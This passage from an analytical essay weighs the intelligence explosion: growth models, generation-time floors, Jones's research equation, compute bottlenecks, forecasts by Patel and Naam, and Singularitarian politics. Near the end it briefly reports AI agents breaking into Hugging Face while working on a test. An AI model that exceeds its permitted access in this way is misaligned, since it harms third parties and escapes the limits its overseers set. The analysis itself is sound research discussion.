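- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
- Capability would rise above every finite level if the rounds went on forever.

Solomonoff's series satisfies the first condition, because 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4. Generation times that shrink towards zero don't always satisfy it. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. The total grows without limit, so there is no date by which all the rounds are over.

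Growth that fails one condition is not singular, however easily it meets the other. Ord illustrates this with two imaginary processes. In the first, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ … years, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is very slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second process is singular, yet it takes about a hundred years to reach its singularity, and after ten years A has risen by only about 10. This is a good reason not to define "explosion" as singular growth, since that definition would include the second process and exclude the first.

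Forecasters who look for signs of an explosion in the data usually look at doubling times, which can mislead. In the example with squaring, A grows about 1,800-fold in the fifth year, equivalent to doubling every 34 days, although each round still takes a full year. Rising growth rates are not proof either. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than any exponential but would never become infinite. Both of Ord's conditions concern the whole future of the process, so measurements over a limited period can be evidence for or against singular growth but cannot prove or disprove it.

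### The shortest possible round

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could make generation times arbitrarily short. Suppose that in Solomonoff's series no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so computers are 32 times as fast after 46.5 months. The next doubling would have taken about three weeks, but with the limit it takes a month, and so does every later one. After 48 months, when the original series reaches infinity, computers in the limited series are 64 times as fast as at the start.

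| Shortest possible doubling | 32 times as fast | About 1,000 times | About a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 46.5 months | just under 48 months | just under 48 months |
| One month | 46.5 months | 51.5 months | 61.5 months |
| Six months | 54 months | 84 months | 144 months |
| Two years | 120 months | 240 months | 480 months |

A floor of one month removes the infinity but delays the millionfold gain by only about fourteen months. People living through it might see little difference, since each year would still bring as much progress as 24 years at the original pace. With a floor of six months, they would have twelve years to see the millionfold gain coming.

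The table also shows that the early rounds take up much of the time. In the series with a one-month floor, the first doubling takes longer than the next five combined. How long such a rise would last therefore depends on how quickly AI systems can produce the first few improvements, as well as on how short the rounds could eventually become.

The floor will depend on which loop produces the improvement, because AI can contribute to its own improvement in several ways. By Ord's estimates, an agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, in seconds. Better methods of pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text, take months. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. The shortest loops affect only a small part of an AI system's capability, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements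 soon if nothing else changes. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

### Phases and ceilings

If generation time has a floor, growth passes through several phases. In Ord's version, human researchers at first improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Models of explosive growth might describe this phase well. When the generations can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability nears a ceiling and levels off, so the last two phases together form something like an S-curve. This sequence assumes that each generation improves capability by the same percentage. If each added a fixed amount instead, growth in the machine-speed phase would be linear.

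Several things could set the ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would have to experiment to learn about the world, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. The best possible silicon chip or neural network may also fall well short of what another design could achieve. The training data might lack information that nobody has written down. Or the first systems in the series might have a defect that stops the process early.

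Benthall works out such limits for prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A program that draws conclusions from data cannot be more accurate than a perfect calculation, or faster than its hardware allows. To predict better than that, it needs new hardware or data from outside itself. Benthall concludes that a program could not bring about an explosion just by rewriting its own algorithms. His argument that rewriting has a limit is convincing, but it doesn't show where that limit lies, or how fast AI systems with access to factories and laboratories could get new hardware and data.

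Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then treating the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. The level at which growth stops also affects how fast it can get. If that level were eight times the starting level, the rise in Solomonoff's series would end after three doublings, or 42 months, before the doubling time fell to a floor of one month. An explosion could then end before it became much faster than ordinary progress.

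### From minutes to decades

If an "explosion" does not require infinite growth, it needs another test. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. It compares how much a gain in AI's research ability helps later research with how much harder the next gain has become. If the number is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. As research gets harder, the number can fall back below 1, and the amplification then stops.

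The length of the cycle limits the speed here too. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an extra improvement can grow by at most 50 per cent every six months, or to 2.25 times its size in a year, however many researchers and chips a laboratory adds. Burtsev's test usefully separates feedback from speed. A laboratory with a huge budget can make rapid progress while its number is below 1, and a number above 1 may go unnoticed at first. But because the test doesn't measure speed, it cannot define an explosion by itself. A process with a number of 1.01 and a two-year cycle would pass, though growth of 1 per cent every two years is too slow to count as an explosion.

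Economists use thresholds instead. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30 per cent a year, which means doubling in under 2.7 years. Sandberg describes a model of Hanson's in which machines that can replace human workers make the economy double in months. The model does not assume that faster growth speeds up technological progress. The economy grows this fast partly because computers improve faster than other technology, and partly because factories can build machine workers to meet demand faster than human workers can grow up. Output could therefore explode, by Davidson's standard, without recursive self-improvement.

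Bostrom's categories are closer to S1 because they measure the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. His worked example, which reaches infinity eighteen months after the crossover, would probably be a moderate takeoff. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, so what he called an intelligence explosion could be a slow takeoff by Bostrom's standard. The rise that the AI Futures Project thinks could happen during 2027 would be a moderate takeoff.

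Writers who agree that there will be an explosion may therefore disagree about its length by a factor of a million or more, since ten years contain over five million minutes. They also make different claims about how AI research works. For capability to double ten times in three days, each doubling would have to take about seven hours. Of the loops Ord describes, only the redesign of scaffolds is clearly that quick, and he expects it to stall. Bostrom also considered the possibility that a single missing insight might turn a mediocre system into a superintelligent one almost at once. But this would be one enormous step, and Good's argument, in which each machine designs the next, gives no particular reason to expect it.

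A takeoff lasting a year or two requires much less, and the growth need not accelerate without limit. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up of research could be dangerous. Companies and governments would then have a tenth of the time to respond to each new system.

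## Whether improvement would keep accelerating

Better AI adds to the effort available for further research, but each discovery leaves harder problems to solve. Progress keeps accelerating only if the effort grows faster than the difficulty. Otherwise, the feedback loop can still speed up research while weakening with each round. People who agree on every definition still disagree about whether effort would outpace difficulty, because the answer depends mostly on how research works.

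### Fishing in a shrinking pond

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence. He challenges what Singularitarians expect to happen next, a long period of exponential or faster growth that ends with machines as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice. He gives this a low prior probability, so he thinks only very strong evidence should persuade us of it.

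That is a fair demand to make of someone who predicts machines a thousand times as intelligent as people. S1 is the weaker claim that machines will soon far surpass the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. It still needs evidence, but it does not depend on growth continuing over many orders of magnitude.

Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to catching fish in a pond without putting any back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the rest are warier and live in deeper water. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew more slowly. Chip-makers kept Moore's law going from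 1971 to 2014 only by greatly increasing their research effort, because research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

AI researchers would also find new discoveries increasingly hard to make, because each discovery leaves fewer for anyone to make. Thorstad accepts that they would escape one cause of the difficulty, which is that people need longer and longer to learn what their predecessors discovered.

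He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and a great deal of energy, and nobody is likely to make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Hardware also has physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much power through them.

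Thorstad concludes that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his example supports a weaker conclusion. The slow tenth of the work would limit research to ten times its old speed, and Ord considers a tenfold speedup potentially dangerous in itself.

### Turing's machines and Bostrom's history

Thorstad also argues that Chalmers and Bostrom do too little to overcome these doubts. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, whose supposedly slight superiority as a designer led to the computer. Thorstad points out that this example starts with skill at design and ends with the machine's intelligence, while a loop needs the same ability at both ends. If the ability is intelligence, many of Turing's contemporaries had more of it and invented nothing comparable. If it is skill at design, Turing's machines had none to pass on, and his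 own lead over the average person may have been enormous. This seems right, so the example gives the thesis almost no support.

Bostrom gave other reasons to expect rapid improvement. Once engineers had copied a human brain in software, they might quickly find ways to simplify it. An AI system could also read the whole Library of Congress or run on more hardware. Thorstad agrees that such things could happen but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting enough for an intelligence explosion. He notes that people already have the Library of Congress and have gained only a limited amount from it. Bostrom also suggested that a single insight might complete a superintelligent program, or that a system's progress might speed up sharply once its general reasoning became good enough to improve it. Thorstad thinks these suggestions merely restate the hope that an explosion will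 happen.

Bostrom thought that the steady doubling in his worked example, which assumes constant effort, roughly matched the history of computing. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant. By 2014, doubling the power of a chip took eighteen times as much research as it had in 1971. He infers that recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of improvement, has been rising.

The figures do not support this inference if the unit is a transistor. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. The later doublings added far more transistors than the early ones for only eighteen times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Thorstad has switched from effort per unit to effort per doubling. He could reply that intelligence has grown much more slowly than transistor counts, as he argues elsewhere,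 but then the answer again depends on the choice of scale.

Comparing the effort a gain supplies with the effort the next gain requires avoids the need to choose a scale. An eighteen-fold rise in effort over 21.5 doublings means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If AI systems running on the latest chips had done the chip research, each doubling would have let twice as many of them run, so the available effort would have risen by 100 per cent while the required effort rose by 14 per cent. The research would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

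This is only a thought experiment. New factories take years to build, and chips are now much closer to their physical limits. But the thought experiment shows that a fall in research productivity cannot by itself rule out an explosion. Thorstad's other examples have the same weakness, because a new drug does not create more drug researchers.

### Jones's equation when AI does the research

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) respond to recent philosophical critics. They distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

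The usual starting point for models of this kind is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI research, it is usually the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given amount of compute can do.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant that sets the productivity of each researcher.
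- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this stepping on toes.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then by the time technology is four times as advanced, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth. Economists call this fishing out, after Thorstad's sort of pond.

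If the number of researchers stays the same and β is above zero, technology's percentage growth rate keeps falling. Jones thought technology had still grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply them much more quickly. Ord shows what happens if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Let C be the compute devoted to research. The amount of labour is then the compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

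dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

Since C does not change, this has the same form as the equation dA/dt = k × A^r from Ord's general account of growth, with

r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is faster than exponential if r is above 1, meaning λ is greater than β. For that to happen, the extra researchers must speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and software becomes four times as efficient. The workforce quadruples, which alone would make progress 2.3 times as fast. If β is 0.5, greater difficulty halves that pace, so the growth rate rises by about 15 per cent overall. If β is 0.7, greater difficulty cuts the pace to 38 per cent of what it would have been, so the growth rate falls by about 13 per cent. A small difference in β determines whether the loop speeds up or slows down, and neither λ nor β is easy to measure.

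The derivation also assumes that AI can do every part of the research, and it ignores generation time.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β without measuring either. When software improves at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must be just enough to offset the growing difficulty. In Jones's equation this means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, and so

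λ / β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of effort.

This ratio is above 1 exactly when Ord's r is above 1, but the two are different numbers. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and r is 1.1.

Eth and Davidson (2025) used a parameter of this kind in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They compared estimates of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than the research effort had grown, which puts the ratio of the two growth rates above 1.

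Evidence from language models makes this plausible. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The ratio would be below 1 only if research effort had grown more than 700-fold in those seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. The number of AI researchers certainly did not grow that fast.

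But the researchers also had more and more chips on which to run experiments. If much of the progress depended on those chips, an estimate that counts only people overstates how productive their work was. Adding AI researchers without adding chips would then achieve less than the ratio suggests.

The ratio also describes human researchers, who differ from one another more than copies of a language model do. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that many agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that adding agents and compute to a problem also adds loss and repetition, and he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. In Jones's equation, λ may be lower for AI than for people. If λ were 0.3, doubling the workforce would speed up progress by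 only 23 per cent, and a β of 0.5 would be more than enough to make growth slow down.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that more labour can't always make up for less skill. If it could, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and the paper calls this implausible. It therefore separates efficiency, which increases the number of automated researchers, from capability, which determines which research tasks AI can do at all. This distinction counts against treating many mediocre AI researchers as equal to a few excellent ones. It also means that a model based on efficiency alone misses what would happen if the researchers became more capable.

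Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50 per cent chance that the software loop would keep progress accelerating without better or more chips. It gives 65 per cent for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80 per cent for one in which AI expands chip production, but those two loops are much slower because they depend on factories.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combined such loops in one model with an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. In a simulation based on recent trends, which assumed that AI did all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. It could do so even with bottlenecks if AI took over further tasks quickly enough. Because AI does not yet do all software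 research, the six years are not a forecast from today.

### Can more thinking replace more chips?

Chips matter less the more easily a laboratory can replace experiments with thought. A very good researcher might design better experiments, or learn from small ones what others learn only from large ones. But an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers eventually have to test it at the larger scale.

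Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If σ is 2, firms use 2 per cent more compute per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to chips. A large amount of one input can make up for a shortage of the other when σ is above 1, but not when it is below 1. At zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so extra researchers achieve nothing without more compute.

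In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what this means for a loop in which only software improves. If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when λ is greater than β, as in Ord's derivation. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas would have to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

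In the intermediate case, σ is exactly 1. If compute and labour matter equally, λ has to be more than twice β, so a ratio of 1.2, which looked sufficient when labour was the only input, would be far too low.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The data begin in 2014 for DeepMind and later for the rest, and end in 2024. They combined headcounts with wages from financial statements and job postings, and used chip rental prices as the price of compute. They then checked how each company's mix of chips and people changed as the relative prices of the two changed.

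Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, so more thinking could easily replace more compute. A second model swapped compute for the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and gave a σ of −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative value, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that more thinking could not replace experiments at all.

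| What researchers need | Estimate of σ | Standard error | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | An explosion on existing chips is possible |
| Experiments near the largest scale | −0.10 | 0.18 | Lack of chips stops it, unless ideas get easier to find |

The results differ because the price of compute fell sharply while the largest AI models grew. A given amount of compute became cheap compared with a researcher's salary, but an experiment on an AI model of the latest size became more expensive. In both the basic model and the second, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the basic model they bought more compute because it had become cheap, whereas in the second they paid more for it because they could not do without it.

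Neither result is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second model most because it holds constant the number of large experiments a company can run. Once the analysis adjusts for training compute, only headcounts are left to determine the estimate. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

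The second model is better framed, since it allows for the possibility that larger AI models need larger experiments. But researchers do not always have to work at full scale. If they learned to predict the behaviour of large models from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one large one. A fixed gain like this would not remove the bottleneck, but AI researchers who kept getting better at such predictions might ease it further with each generation.

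### A loop that is not yet strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it works now, while people still do much of the research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as people and training compute. This happens only if a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency raises the pace of further improvements by more than 1 per cent. The rise affects the pace by changing how hard the next idea is to find and by making AI more capable, which helps with the research. In Ord's simpler model, the first effect is 1 − β, the second is λ, and their sum is r.

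Using the Epoch Capabilities Index to apply the test, they calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive to sustain an acceleration. From reports of how much AI helped engineers, they estimated that each point had added about 9 per cent since coding agents came into use. By this estimate the loop was too weak, but it was getting stronger.

In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration behind these figures "very loose". They considered whether shortages of data, chips or experiments might stop an acceleration from lasting, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

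The writer Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam presents this estimate with a link to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong. When people using the same model can disagree this much, we cannot yet tell from the data how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

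Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with other technologies. But he argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. His argument is good because it fits both Jones's equation, in which steady progress requires ever more effort, and Google DeepMind's steady index.

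Naam also wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR later estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled, which weakens his point but does not amount to runaway acceleration. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

The loop's present strength is also an unreliable guide to its future strength, because people still do the parts of the research that AI does badly, and those parts slow down the rest. If AI learned to do them too, the loop could strengthen suddenly, and a measurement from 2026 cannot show by how much.

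### Patel's avalanche

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to take over those remaining parts soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

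AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord points out that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or discovering new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that AI research needs it less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know which method trains a better model. An AI could find many such methods through persistence and wide reading. He cites an AI researcher, Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

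The comparison with mathematics is weakest in how much computing it takes to test an idea. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing, but it may take a large and expensive run to show that a new training method works. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, AI could produce thousands of promising methods, but most could not be tested until more chips were available.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, also addresses the objection that AI is still narrow, since GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot do the job of his video editor. Patel agrees that it is narrow, but says it does nearly everything much better than GPT-3 did. He expects AI that is unusually good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and so to produce more general systems. This answers the objection that a narrow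 system could not start the process, but it assumes the pace of progress that is in dispute.

Cindy Wu raised the other doubt on X, arguing that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague ideas into measures that a system cannot cheat. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as the loss on unseen text, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argues that successful methods carry over to many other tasks. Engineers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to be good at generating images.

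Loss is a less convincing measure after 2026, when it fell much faster at OpenAI while broader indices of capability rose at the same rate as before. The video-game test is better because it measures how quickly a system learns something new, which is close to Chollet's account of intelligence. But a system could do well on all of Patel's tests and still be poor at work where nobody can score the result.

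Patel and a Princeton student compared public collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering text and generating it artificially, which machine-learning researchers work on without expert knowledge of other fields. If so, AI that can do their job could also improve its own training data. The study covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't show where AI would find good practice tasks in medicine or law.

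### A burst of progress that slows down

Neither Patel's forecast nor S1 requires progress to accelerate forever. Automating research would first cause a sudden jump in research effort. Even if the difficulty of finding new ideas then grew faster than AI could compensate for, the effect of that jump would take time to wear off.

Suppose that automation multiplies the research effort by ten, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.7, and that software had been improving at the rate implied by the 700-fold gain since 2019. Then r is 0.9, so the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration. The jump in effort makes research about four times as fast, but the pace then begins to fall. The first year brings as much progress as the previous pace would have brought in 3.4 years. Software becomes a thousand times more efficient in about two years and eight months, instead of seven and a half years at the old pace.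 Research is then still twice as fast as it was before the jump.

A skeptic could therefore be right that progress would slow down, and several years of progress could still happen in one. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model this more fully in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The size of the burst in their model depends on how much automation speeds up research at the start, the returns to research after that, and how far software is from its physical limits. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one.

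Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's distinction between a weak and a strong hypothesis matters here because Thorstad's arguments about difficulty and physical limits are mainly reasons to doubt growth that keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude. They give much less reason to doubt a burst of rapid progress that later slows, and such a burst could carry AI past the best human experts if it started close to their level. Bottlenecks are a stronger reason to doubt a burst, because a shortage of chips could limit the initial jump.

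The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) goes further in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, where he doubts that people worried about safety should be arguing about an explosion at all. He had already written, when introducing Naam's essay on his blog, that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not there was an explosion in 2027. The difference still matters for S2, because people who have until 2040 to prepare can try things that people with a year cannot.

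### Evidence that would change minds

The most direct evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be a laboratory whose progress kept speeding up with the same staff and the same number of chips. Naam and Thorstad would then have to explain where the extra progress came from. So far, companies have added chips and improved their AI at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. A shortage of power or money that stopped a company from buying chips for a year would be a natural test. If its research slowed drastically while the AIs doing the research kept improving, Patel and Davidson would have to take the compute bottleneck much more seriously.

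Instead of waiting for a shortage, a company could give some research teams twice as many chips and others twice as many AI agents, and compare their progress. This would measure how far thought can replace experiments much better than 27 observations of headcounts and estimated wages. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that would be easier to publish, such as how quickly each company's algorithms are becoming more efficient, how it divides research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of its technical advances comes from AI.

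These measurements could shift opinion without settling the dispute. An r of 1.1 this year would be evidence for continued acceleration and an r of 0.9 would be evidence against it, but r could change next year, and the available measures are too rough to tell 1.1 from 0.9. Ord suggests also watching how r changes over time and how much laboratories can shorten the time between generations of AI.

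Patel's view will be easier to test if AI comes to match the best human researchers. He expects the following year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. If laboratories automate their research and still advance only as fast as they did in 2026, he will have been wrong about the effect of automation, even if he was right about when it would arrive. Thorstad's prediction of a slowdown is harder to test because it has no date, and a burst of faster progress lasting two or three years would not refute it.

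## Which political commitments follow from the claim

Governments and companies will probably have to act before anyone can run those tests. Expecting an intelligence explosion does not settle what they should do. Believers have disagreed about this since the movement began, and the best known of them changed sides while still expecting an explosion.

### The movement's own principles

Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* lists nine principles, and five of them bear on politics:

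- Activism: a Singularitarian looks for opportunities to help, and creates them if there are none.
- Globalism: a Singularitarian must be willing to share whatever fate they expect for most of humanity. Someone who hopes to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind does not qualify.
- Solidarity: humanity's best chance of survival is to create a singularity as fast as possible.
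- Independence: each Singularitarian pursues the goal as their own, without needing permission from the others, and nobody has authority over the rest.
- Nonsuppression: Singularitarians do not try to stop other people from developing technology, even technology they think dangerous.

Yudkowsky's main argument for Solidarity was that someone would eventually build a superweapon or a superintelligence, that people could choose only which came first, and that a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. He also thought that delay would mean people now alive would die of old age, and that the coercion needed for a long delay would drive the work into secret laboratories run by rogue states or terrorists.

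He applied Nonsuppression even to a technology he feared. He expected nanotechnology (here, machines that build things atom by atom) to cause a very short global war, yet he opposed banning or regulating it. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave its development to worse people, and that technologists who each tried to suppress the inventions they feared would end up sabotaging one another. He also expected that if Congress regulated nanotechnology, it would go on to regulate AI. He did accept government efforts to stop a dangerous technology from spreading once it existed, as with nuclear weapons.

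Yudkowsky said this hostility to regulation came from the movement's origins in "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", whose supporters wanted markets to replace the state. He traced the movement's dislike of authority partly to the Extropians. But he added that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument". His own arguments depend on beliefs about rogue states, Congress and nanotechnology, and someone who expects a singularity could reject all of these beliefs.

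Under these principles, most people have no say in the decision, although everyone shares in the outcome. Yudkowsky even suggested that a singularity that killed everyone, himself included, might be a goal all of humanity could share if it created something better, but none of the nine principles requires a Singularitarian to find out whether humanity does share it.

The sociologist and left-wing transhumanist James Hughes traced the history of these divisions in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002). Some of the scientists who imagined redesigning the human body in the 1920s, such as J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, were socialists. Much of the left later grew suspicious of technology, and by the 1990s the best-known transhumanists were the libertarian Extropians. Hughes wanted democratic governments to regulate the new technologies and make them available to everyone. The label TESCREAL,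 which Gebru and Torres apply to seven movements including Singularitarianism, covers both him and the Extropians.

Hughes thought the Singularity appealed to libertarians because "it does not require any specific collective action". He also expected it to raise up a technical elite and probably wipe out everyone else. *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, a reply from someone at the Singularity Institute, asked what the institute's staff were doing all day, "knitting sweaters?" It also said the *Principles* contradict the charge of elitism, which is fair, since the principle of Globalism rules out a singularity for the few. The reply is weaker on collective action. A small private institute that sets out to change the world is acting, but Hughes could answer that it was not asking voters or governments to do anything.

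Later singularitarians have asked for more. Transpolitica's *The principles in depth* includes methods to ensure that people develop technology responsibly, and covers how to enforce its recommendations. Its author, who accepts the label "singularitarian", proposes something close to what Nonsuppression forbade.

### What the forecast leaves out

Singularitarians forecast that machines will probably soon far surpass the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. To derive a policy from this forecast, a believer also has to decide whether the outcome will be good if nobody intervenes, whether anyone can change it, and who should do so.

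A rough calculation shows how much the added premises matter. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky put deaths at 150,000 a day, which is about 55 million a year, or 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. If a good singularity would end death at once, a bad one would kill everybody, and only people now living count, then waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a bad outcome by more than about 0.7 percentage points. For anyone who also cares about future generations, a much smaller reduction would justify the delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing and a year's delay would not.

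The young Yudkowsky thought waiting to build superintelligence would raise the risk, because nanotechnology might arrive first. He now thinks building it with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so even a small chance of finding better methods would justify waiting. The two positions lead to opposite policies, although in both he expects machines to far surpass people.

The main programmes differ in the same way:

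| Programme | If nobody intervenes | What intervention can do | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | The outcome is good | Mostly cause harmful delay | Inventors and markets |
| A careful company first | A careless company may win | Put safer hands on the work | The careful company |
| A careful state first | A hostile state may win | Gain a lead, then use it for safety | A democratic government |
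| Halt by treaty | Everyone dies | Prevent anyone from building it | Governments together |

### Andreessen's case for speed

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that technology is the main source of growth and human welfare, and that markets direct it better than planners do. He cited Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and called for deliberately advancing technology so that this upward spiral would continue. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and compared blocking the development of an AI that would have saved lives to murder. He also listed "existential risk" among the names for what he called a demoralization campaign against technology.

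This is the cost-of-delay argument with the risk of AI left out. In an essay earlier that year, Andreessen had explained why he left it out, writing that AI is mathematics and code and has no more reason to kill people than a toaster has. But an AI system can do harm without wanting to. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on a test that people had set them, and the break-in harmed the company whether or not the agents had desires of their own.

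Andreessen's programme also depends less on an intelligence explosion than the others do, because his general case for faster technology doesn't require machines to ever design their successors.

Some people who want rapid progress also support slowing down. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". "Pacing the frontier" was the slogan of a 2026 open letter about slowing the most advanced AI development. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a signatory, Dean Ball, who says that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. They therefore want to prevent the steepest part of an explosion rather than stop AI. However, a company that slows down alone may lose its customers, and companies that agree to slow down together risk antitrust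 suits. Chatbot subscribers filed one such suit in September.

### A careful company or a careful state

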